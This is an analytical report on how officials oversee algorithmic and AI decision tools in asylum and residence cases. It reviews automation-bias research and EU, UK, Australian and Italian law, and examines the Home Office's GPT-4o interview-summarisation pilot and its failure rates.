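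How far the result applies to status decisions depends on the tool. The admissions officers were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters, and treated the score as a rough guide to which files needed attention. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. A parole board that finds a risk score in a thick dossier is in a fairly similar position. An official with four minutes to check a recommendation to refuse Leila is in a different position, because she has less time and the tool has already proposed an answer. The result applies least well to an age estimate for a young person without papers, where there may be little other evidence to weigh against the estimate.

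University admissions also differ from refugee decisions because a university picks a class from many good applicants, and no single selection is correct. A refugee is entitled to recognition however many other people qualify, so even a small effect of chance would be harder to excuse in refugee decisions.

### Advice that people knew to be discriminatory

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist biased advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended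 on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Some professionals chose without help. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told these professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

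The warning did not make them less likely to follow it. But in a conference abstract on the study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants took the AI's advice in only 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing between the two applicants by tossing a coin would have matched the advice half the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and those with AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithmic advice, rather than automation bias.

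Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the advantage for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians. A tool that slightly sways many decisions in the same direction can do harm even if its users do not always follow it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when its advice matched their preferences, and overrode the fair model to suit those preferences. This resembles selective adherence, but there is a simpler explanation. A recruiter who prefers German applicants will often agree with a model that favors them, even if he never looks at its advice. In the study's own analysis, participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with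 no AI. The professionals kept their prejudices when they had AI, but it is less clear that those prejudices determined which advice they followed.

In the Commission's summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The participants were not public officials, and they judged strangers from six facts in a table, so the 55 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for asylum offices. The follow-up interviews with 13 professionals are perhaps more relevant. The professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Asylum officials also lack this feedback, and some work for ministries that want fewer applicants to succeed.

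The generic model was also more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 91 per cent compared with about 85 per cent for the fair model. Following it could therefore increase a participant's pay but make treatment less equal. A government could face the same conflict if adding nationality made a tool better at predicting who would overstay a visa.

### What earlier experiments found

Early research on algorithmic advice produced conflicting results. As Lee and colleagues recount, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to discount its forecasts, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Other researchers studying automation bias found that people missed errors they had the information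 to detect.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied deference to algorithms in public administration in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In their first experiment, participants assessed teachers when a prediction of a teacher's performance contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, but they could have deferred too much to both.

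In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did so whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person, so replacing the software with a human adviser would not have removed this bias.

The participants in these two experiments were members of the Dutch public. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the result may not last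 once memory of the scandal fades, or hold in countries that have had no such scandal.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023, cited in Gaudeul et al.) found that front-line officials trusted AI recommendations when these confirmed their professional judgment. This need not involve prejudice, since an official with good grounds for a view can reasonably trust a tool that agrees with it. But if officials trust only advice that confirms what they already think, the tool will make them more confident without correcting their mistakes.

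Lee and colleagues describe laboratory experiments by Green and Chen (2021) in which risk scores also changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. This could undermine a policy's aims even if the scores made predictions more accurate. In a detention decision, for example, an officer has to weigh the chance that someone will abscond against the harm of locking them up. A risk score estimates only that chance, but seeing it may lead the officer to give the risk more weight, and so to defer to the tool on a question it was never meant to answer.

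### Courts and child-welfare hotlines

Studies of real institutions, several of which Lee and colleagues review, have generally found that algorithms have less influence than laboratory studies suggest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that some American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. Changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but this result would be unlikely if judges simply did what the score suggested.

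Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the designers had expected did not appear. Whether the judges were wrong to depart from the scores is partly a moral question, since youth can make someone both more likely to reoffend and less blameworthy.

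A bail reform in Kentucky set a recommended default based on risk scores, which judges could override. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. These overrides increased the racial gap in pretrial detention.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The workers' own judgment reduced the gap to 9 per cent.

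De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers at a child-welfare hotline who sometimes saw a score that misstated the risk. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. This is some of the best evidence that officials can tell good advice from bad. It also shows why a ministry should not judge its staff by how often they agree with a tool, because agreement ought to fall when the tool is wrong.

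Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. A reviewer who behaves this way can override the algorithm at a reasonable rate but do so mostly in the wrong cases.

Official records can fail to show that officials used discretion. Brayne and Christin (2021) observed a large American police department and a criminal court, where staff often resisted algorithmic tools. When an organisation did adopt them, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the work. For example, an immigration officer who knew which answers led to a recommendation to detain could change an answer and then accept the result, and the record would show perfect agreement with the tool.

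### Why the results differ

The studies get different results partly because they measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human adviser, Lee and colleagues compared one score with another, and Imai and colleagues compared having a score with not having one. For example, an official who follows any adviser and becomes stricter whenever a file contains a score of any kind could show no effect in the first two comparisons and a large effect in the third.

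The official's knowledge from outside the tool probably matters most. The hotline workers had information from the caller and the county's records, and the admissions officers had essays and letters. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had the same six facts as the model, so they had little basis for spotting its mistakes. In a test of algorithm-assisted student advising at Georgia State University, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) estimated that advisers had plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions. An asylum official who has interviewed Daniel herself is better able to disagree with a tool than a colleague who sees only the tool's summary.

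The form of the advice matters too. A band from one to ten leaves the official to work out what to do, whereas a recommended default makes one answer easier and requires an explanation for any other. Lee and colleagues warn that their result may not hold where scores are closely tied to decisions, or where an institution rewards staff for following the scores. They cite Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), who found that biased hiring recommendations from language models did change people's decisions. They also cite Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2026), who found that working with algorithms that restricted their autonomy made people more likely to behave unethically and to shift responsibility elsewhere.

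Prejudice and feedback may explain some of the remaining differences. Discretion reduced the racial gap in Allegheny County and widened it in Kentucky, so letting officials override a tool can make outcomes more or less equal. Virginia's judges had several years to form an opinion of the risk scores. An official who never learns what happened to the people she refused has much less evidence about a tool's accuracy, and may come to trust or distrust it for unrelated reasons.

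None of these studies followed officials deciding asylum, residence or disputed-age cases, so they don't show how often officials defer in those cases. They do suggest that deference is likely to be greatest where the tool supplies the main evidence, the official has little time, and disagreeing takes effort. Selective adherence is a greater danger where the decision depends on credibility, because stereotypes about where someone comes from can easily influence an official's impression of their honesty.

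A ministry could measure some of this by copying the admissions experiment. When it had two equally defensible versions of a tool, it could randomly choose which version's output officials saw and compare their decisions on cases where the versions disagreed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the design had real consequences for applicants who were assigned the lower score, though the experiment detected no harm to any particular group. In a status decision, the consequence could be detention or removal, so before acting on a refusal, the ministry would need to have another official reconsider the case of anyone assigned the less favourable output.

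## What does the law require of the human in the decision?

Suppose an official opens Leila's application for permanent residence. The first page is the tool's recommendation to refuse it on the grounds that her employment records are probably false, followed by sixty pages of payslips, contracts and tax records. The official has the power to decide otherwise, but he accepts the recommendation after ninety seconds, and Leila receives a refusal with his name on it. Whether this was lawful depends on where she lives and which rule her lawyer relies on, because some rules concern how much the official influenced the result and others only whether he acted at all.

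### When a refusal counts as automated

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Refusing someone residence has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 covers Leila's case depends on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

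An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Contract and consent are of little use to a ministry. It has no contract with Leila, and she could hardly consent freely when it decides whether she may stay, so it needs a law that authorises the automation and contains suitable safeguards. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22 requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It does not repeat this list for decisions that a law authorises, which leaves parliaments some room to choose the safeguards.

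Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. A program cannot decide on the basis of such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Leila's tax record contains little such data, but the asylum claim of Daniel, the journalist, may consist almost entirely of it.

The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on automated decisions cover approvals like the one in Leila's case. Under them, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Routinely applying a tool's output without actually influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must do more than make a token gesture, and should consider all the relevant data.

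The guidelines set no minimum time for review, and a fixed minimum would make little sense. An official can establish in ninety seconds that an applicant has not paid the fee, but he cannot check eight years of employment records that quickly, since sixty pages would get a second and a half each. If he read only the recommendation, Leila has a strong argument that the decision was fully automated. If it was, and no law authorised that, the refusal was unlawful even if her records were false. But if a court finds that he did consider her case, however badly, she can no longer rely on Article 22.

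### A score that is already a decision

The EU's Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had not made a decision, because the lender chose whether to lend.

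The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view, the lender had made the decision, so SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation of the score, even though the lender could not provide one. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they have never invoked it.

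The ruling concerned contracts and two separate businesses, so it does not settle Leila's case. It would apply most easily if another body had produced the score, for instance if the tax authority had rated the reliability of her records and sent the rating to the ministry. When a ministry runs its own tool, it holds all the information, so quite the same gap in protection does not arise. But the ministry could evade Article 22 just as easily by putting an official at the end of the process. Leila's lawyer would argue that the real decision came before the official opened the file, and the ministry would reply that the official was free to disagree.

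The Court did not quantify "strongly". It relied on the finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals, but agreement alone does not show that the decision-maker deferred to the score. A court that looked only at the agreement rate might treat decisions as automated when careful officials agree with an excellent tool, and as human when careless officials override their tool more often.

If Leila's refusal does count as automated, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court explained this right in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested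 that showing how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For example, the ministry could tell Leila that the tool would not have flagged her if her tax record had included the missing months. A trade secret does not automatically block such a request, because a regulator or court can examine the material and weigh both sides' interests.

### Britain's replacement for Article 22

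Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

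A British ministry that uses only ordinary personal data no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or a specific authorising law before it lets a program refuse someone, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. It must also have measures that inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Nothing in this list requires the ministry to act before the refusal takes effect, so Leila could lose her job before a human intervenes.

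The older approach still applies to sensitive data. Under Article 22B, a fully automated decision that relies even partly on such data is allowed only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either needed for a contract or required or authorised by law. Daniel therefore keeps more protection than Leila. The distinction makes some sense as privacy law, since political opinions are more sensitive than payslips, but it has little to do with what the two of them stand to lose.

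Article 22A treats a decision as fully automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess someone's characteristics or behaviour. A tool that judges whether Leila's records are honest clearly does this. The ninety-second approval probably fails the test for the same reason it would fail under the EU guidelines. The ministry would then have broken a prohibition in the EU, while in Britain it would owe Leila four safeguards and might have done nothing wrong if it already offered them to everyone.

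Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament, on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in certain kinds of case. A minister could use this power to exclude approvals by anyone who has not opened the evidence or, under pressure to clear a backlog, to declare that a brief check is enough. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026, but guidance cannot override such regulations.

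The Act has separate rules for law enforcement and the intelligence services. When the police or another law enforcement body makes a fully automated decision, it can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as public security, provided that it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services have a much easier test to meet, because their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who could have rejected a recommendation had that opportunity, even if he did not use it. The services' assessments can influence whether a minister takes away someone's citizenship, although the services do not issue residence permits themselves.

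### Proposals to change the EU rule

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025. It would set out when organisations may make fully automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make such decisions easier. The three permitted grounds would remain, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

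The text has changed several times as member states negotiate in the Council of the EU. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed an early compromise in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the Commission's changes to Article 22. A May 2026 draft (Council of the EU, 2026) reworded the article but seems to have kept the person's right as the starting point, along with the minimum safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent.

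The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should have its own position in February. The Council and the Parliament must then agree on a common text, and Article 22 applies unchanged until a new law takes effect. The outcome will probably matter more to banks than to ministries, because a ministry would rely on EU or national law that authorises fully automated decisions with suitable safeguards. The current article, the Commission's proposal and the May draft all allow this.

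### What the AI Act expects of the overseer

Data protection law deals mainly with cases in which no person really decided. The EU's AI Act also covers decision-support tools, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists tools that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, including tools that assess the reliability of evidence. Leila's tool clearly fits this description. The entry does not mention naturalisation, so the strictest duties might not apply to a similar tool for citizenship applications unless it fits another entry.

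Summarising tools may also be exempt from the oversight rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A supplier could argue that shortening Daniel's interview is preparatory and involves no profiling. The supplier must document that assessment and show it to the national authorities on request. If its argument succeeds, the oversight rules do not apply, even though the tool may have left out the sentence on which Daniel's claim depended.

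Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

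This wording is weaker than it seems, because an official can be aware of automation bias and still show it. A supplier might point to a training slide or an on-screen warning as evidence of compliance, but in the European Commission's recruitment and lending experiment, warning people about discriminatory advice did not make them less likely to follow it. Article 14 also does not require the official to read the file. It governs how companies design systems, so the official in Leila's case could receive an excellent system and ignore everything in it that makes oversight possible.

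Article 26 also requires the ministry to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not mention time, but it is hard to see how an official without enough time has the necessary support. If the ministry expects an official to make 280 decisions in a seven-hour day, the official has ninety seconds for each file. In that case, the problem began with whoever set the target, and blaming it on the official's carelessness would overlook most of it.

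Article 27 also requires a public body to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the ministry will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. If a ministry wrote "an official reviews every recommendation" without saying how long each review lasts, its assessment would be weak. Leila might never learn this, because suppliers and authorities register migration tools in a non-public part of the EU database.

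The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Such a system identifies people by comparing, for example, a face in a crowd with a database. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Governments have most reason to use these systems in those fields, so the exception could apply to many of the cases the rule would otherwise cover. The two-person requirement doesn't affect Leila's case, since one official is enough for a recommendation to refuse residence.

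### A right to an explanation

The AI Act gives affected people rights that do not depend on how long the official spent on the decision. Under Article 26, the ministry must tell Leila that it used a high-risk system to help decide her case. Under Article 86, she can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

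The "main elements" should at least include the missing months in Leila's tax record. But EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation, and Article 86 does not require the ministry to reconsider its decision. Even if Leila learned exactly why the tool flagged her, she would need another law to get the refusal overturned. She can complain to the authority that supervises the system, usually a data protection regulator, but its main task is to make ministries and suppliers comply with the Act, not to decide who gets a permit.

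EU courts have required similar explanations where no AI was involved. In 2020 the Court of Justice considered the cases of two people to whom the Netherlands had refused visas because another member state regarded each as a threat. It held that the refusal must name the objecting state, give the specific ground and, where appropriate, convey the essence of the reasons. A government's objection differs from a software flag, but in either case someone told only that another source has objected can do nothing with that information.

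### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. For the systems in Annex III, the rules on classification, design and use, including Articles 14, 26 and 27, now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists migration among the fields affected.

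Public authorities have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, if a high-risk system enters service before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model came onto the market or entered service. If one country first used a vetting tool in 2027 and another bought the same model in 2028, both could therefore wait until 2030. AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and asylum seekers' fingerprints, must comply by the end of 2030 if they were in service by August 2027.

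It is less clear when the right to an explanation starts to apply. Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, which the European Parliament and Council of the EU did not postpone, so on the general timetable it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. A ministry could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain, and that its older tools are exempt until 2030. Leila could reply that Annex III already describes her case, and that lawmakers would have included Article 86 in the list of postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it. Courts will have to decide whether to follow the wording of the delay, which supports Leila, or the structure of the Act, which supports the ministry.

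Since February 2025, organisations have had a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, but the same regulation weakened it. They previously had to do their best to ensure that the people who operate their systems had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. If the official approves Leila's refusal in December 2026, this will be the main AI Act duty concerning his competence, and a short course may satisfy it.

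### Listening and deciding for oneself

English courts developed rules on how officials must make decisions long before officials used computers. One rule forbids an authority to fetter its discretion, which means committing itself in advance to how it will decide. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a company applied for government grants towards gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the ministry refused because its policy was to give nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal. An authority that handles many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, but it must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

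A recommendation tool can work like such a policy. The ministry may use it for every application without fettering its officials' discretion, as long as they can depart from it and are prepared to. If Leila sends a letter from the hotel's accountant explaining that the payroll was late, and the official replies that he always follows the tool, he has broken the rule. If she sent nothing new, a single quick approval of the tool's recommendation is weaker evidence of a breach, because it does not show that he would have refused to listen. The rule also fits discretionary decisions better than fact-finding, because an official has no discretion to treat genuine payslips as false.

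When reviewing how an official established the facts, courts can use a principle from *Tameside*, a 1976 case about school selection. A decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. The right question here is whether Leila worked in the months she claimed, so an official who asked only whether the tool had flagged her asked the wrong one.

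The other old rule is that a person given a decision by Parliament may not delegate it without authority. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland, and the Minister of Housing followed a policy of refusing permission unless the Minister of Agriculture had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the Minister of Housing, though he had signed it, had in effect let his colleague decide. Leila's lawyer could similarly argue that the official let the tool, or the company that configured it, decide. The ministry would answer that asking for advice is not delegation, which is true if the official then weighs the advice.

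British ministers do not decide most cases themselves. Under the principle in *Carltona* (1943), a civil servant's decision is legally the minister's own, because the minister answers to Parliament for it. A court might extend this reasoning to software under the minister's control, or might hold that only a person can decide on a minister's behalf. Even among people, the principle has limits, and a decision can be unlawful if the law required the minister to make it personally. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams without trial. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the detention was unlawful because the Secretary of State had to consider the case personally, and it overturned Adams's convictions for trying to escape. Parliament passed legislation in 2023 to treat such orders as valid.

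These rules protect Leila by requiring the official to exercise their own judgment. If she wins her challenge, the court will normally quash the refusal and send the case back. A different official can then lawfully refuse her again after reading the file properly.

### Does a decision need a mind?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to decide whether a letter from the tax office contained a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. An official entered details into a system that generated letters from templates, and the resulting letter offered to accept about A$839,000, described as including the interest. The official had not checked the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later demanded more interest, saying nobody had decided to waive it.

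Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had never concluded that the tax office should give up the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed while governments automated more of their work, and that it was unfair to let an authority disown a letter that any reasonable reader would take as a decision.

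The official in Leila's case probably satisfies the majority's test. He saw a recommendation to refuse, concluded that he would accept it and did so. The judges did not require an official to think for long or well. If a program had sent the refusal by itself, the ministry might not have decided her application at all under this test. That could help Leila if her old permit lasts until there is a decision. But if the program had sent her an approval by mistake, the ministry could say it had never made that decision, even after she had turned down a job abroad.

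Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats the results as the minister's own, so these decisions require no human mental process. This legal fiction establishes that a decision exists and who is responsible for it, but it does not ensure that a person has considered the applicant's case.

### Italy's sole responsible person

Unusually, Italy's Law 132 of 2025 mentions the official's autonomy directly. Article 14 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions. They must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person who decides, and that person remains solely responsible for the measures and procedures in which AI was used. Public bodies must also let the people concerned know how the AI works and keep its use traceable. Article 15 is stricter for courts, where only judges may interpret and apply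 the law, assess facts and evidence, and issue rulings.

The law builds on earlier Italian cases in which software had assigned teachers to posts, some far from home, in ways the teachers could not understand. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted the use of algorithms in principle but required that people be able to learn how the algorithms work and that a human be able to check, confirm or reject the result.

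Respecting the autonomy of the official who approved Leila's refusal means that the ministry should not force him to accept the recommendation. But if Article 14 makes him solely responsible, the ministry and the supplier can both blame him when the recommendation is wrong. The article does require training and organisational measures, though public bodies must pay for them out of existing resources. If he has 280 files a day, he cannot use his freedom to reject the recommendation, but he is still responsible for the result. This is very close to the moral crumple zone that Elish described. A court could avoid the problem by reading the article's words on sole responsibility as a ban on blaming the software, while still holding the ministry liable for a process in which nobody could decide properly.

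### Which rules a signature can satisfy

The rules give different answers to the ninety-second approval, and some of them would hardly notice it.

| Rule | Main protection | Is the ninety-second approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Affected person | No, if the official had no real influence on the result |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Affected person | Probably not, but the ministry may then owe only safeguards |
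| UK test for intelligence services | Affected person, weakly | Yes, because he could have rejected the recommendation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Official's judgment, and through it the affected person | Possibly, if the design, training and support were adequate |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | It makes no difference, because Leila can ask for an explanation either way |
| Fettering and delegation | Official's judgment, and through it the affected person | No, if he would not listen or let the tool decide |
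| *Pintarich* | Neither directly | Probably, because he reached a conclusion and acted on it |
| Italy's Law 132 | Official's judgment | Perhaps on paper, if nobody made him accept |

Article 22 and its British replacement give fewer rights to people whose cases receive real but poor human attention than to people whose cases receive none. If the official had spent twenty minutes on Leila's file and wrongly trusted the tool, she would lose the specific rights that come with a fully automated decision. A ministry could therefore reduce its obligations by making reviews slightly better. This is a good incentive, but only until the reviews are good enough for a court to call them meaningful. Article 86 has no such threshold, so it is more useful to most applicants, at least once it is clear that it applies.

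Leila would also have difficulty proving that the official spent only ninety seconds on her case, because the letter shows only his name. She can ask for her personal data, and if the ministry's system recorded when he opened and closed the file, those times may show how long he spent on it. The AI Act will require authorities to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs may record only what the tool did. If a ministry keeps no record of how long officials spend on a case, it will find it easier to defend a signature as evidence of human review, but it will also have more trouble discovering that its staff have stopped reading the files.

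Even with the times, Leila might win only a new decision. A court that quashes one refusal would normally leave the daily target in place, so the next official might also have ninety seconds for her file. Article 26 could eventually let a regulator challenge the target, on the ground that it fails to support the people who oversee the tool.

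## What has happened where AI already shapes status decisions?

A British asylum official can now read a language model's summary of an interview before reading the interview. An American immigration officer can point a phone at a stranger in the street and get a name, a nationality and an immigration record. Neither system formally decides anyone's status, so both governments can say that humans make the decisions.

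### How Britain's asylum tools work

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to answer questions about conditions in applicants' countries. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published in October 2026, both tools run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

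The first tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The model extracts the information specified in its instructions and writes a short document for the official who will decide the claim. The Home Office has refused to publish those instructions. In the pilot, the designers kept the tool simple by leaving out references to where in the transcript each statement came from, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

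The second tool, Asylum Policy Search, works like a chatbot. An official handling the claim of Daniel, the journalist, might ask whether the army in his country detains reporters. The tool searches the Home Office's notes on that country and answers with references. The notes already condense reports from elsewhere, so the tool's answers are in effect summaries of summaries. The answer also depends on the question, so an official who asks about journalists in general might not learn that the danger falls mainly on those who write about the army.

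The Home Office gave the policy tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summarising tool from April 2026. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to parliament, that the summarising tool had become operational on 27 April, but said in another answer on the same day that it had not.

### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tried the summarising tool in two offices during 2024. Officials with summaries recorded 334 cases, and a comparison group recorded 95. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts (32 per cent).

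Technical specialists checked every summary before an official saw it. They removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or lacking information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot found that decisions were of similar quality in both groups, but because these summaries had been removed, it could not show what happens when an official receives a bad one. The 23 minutes also include only the officials' time. A specialist who looks for omissions has to read the transcript, so checking every summary could take more time than the tool saves.

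Of the 26 officials who answered a survey, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. About six officials (23 per cent) were not fully confident in it.

Researchers interviewed 11 officials, and none thought the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. The Home Office concluded that users did not feel the tool reduced their autonomy. Officials can reliably report whether they felt pressure to decide a certain way, but they can report much less reliably whether an omission affected their decisions, because someone who never noticed a missing fact cannot say what difference it would have made.

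In its pilot in late 2024, the policy tool saved officials an average of 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Of the 39 people who answered the survey, 79 per cent were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately, though users could also be confident in an answer that was fluent but wrong. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, objects that the Home Office appears to have measured users' confidence in the tool but not its accuracy.

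### Forty-five failures in 203

After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), citing the ministry's replies to freedom of information requests, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, with no result stated for the other 19. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports a failure rate of 22 per cent from Open Rights Group's full report, which matches 45 out of 203. Both accounts draw on the same disclosures, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the specialists judged the summaries correctly.

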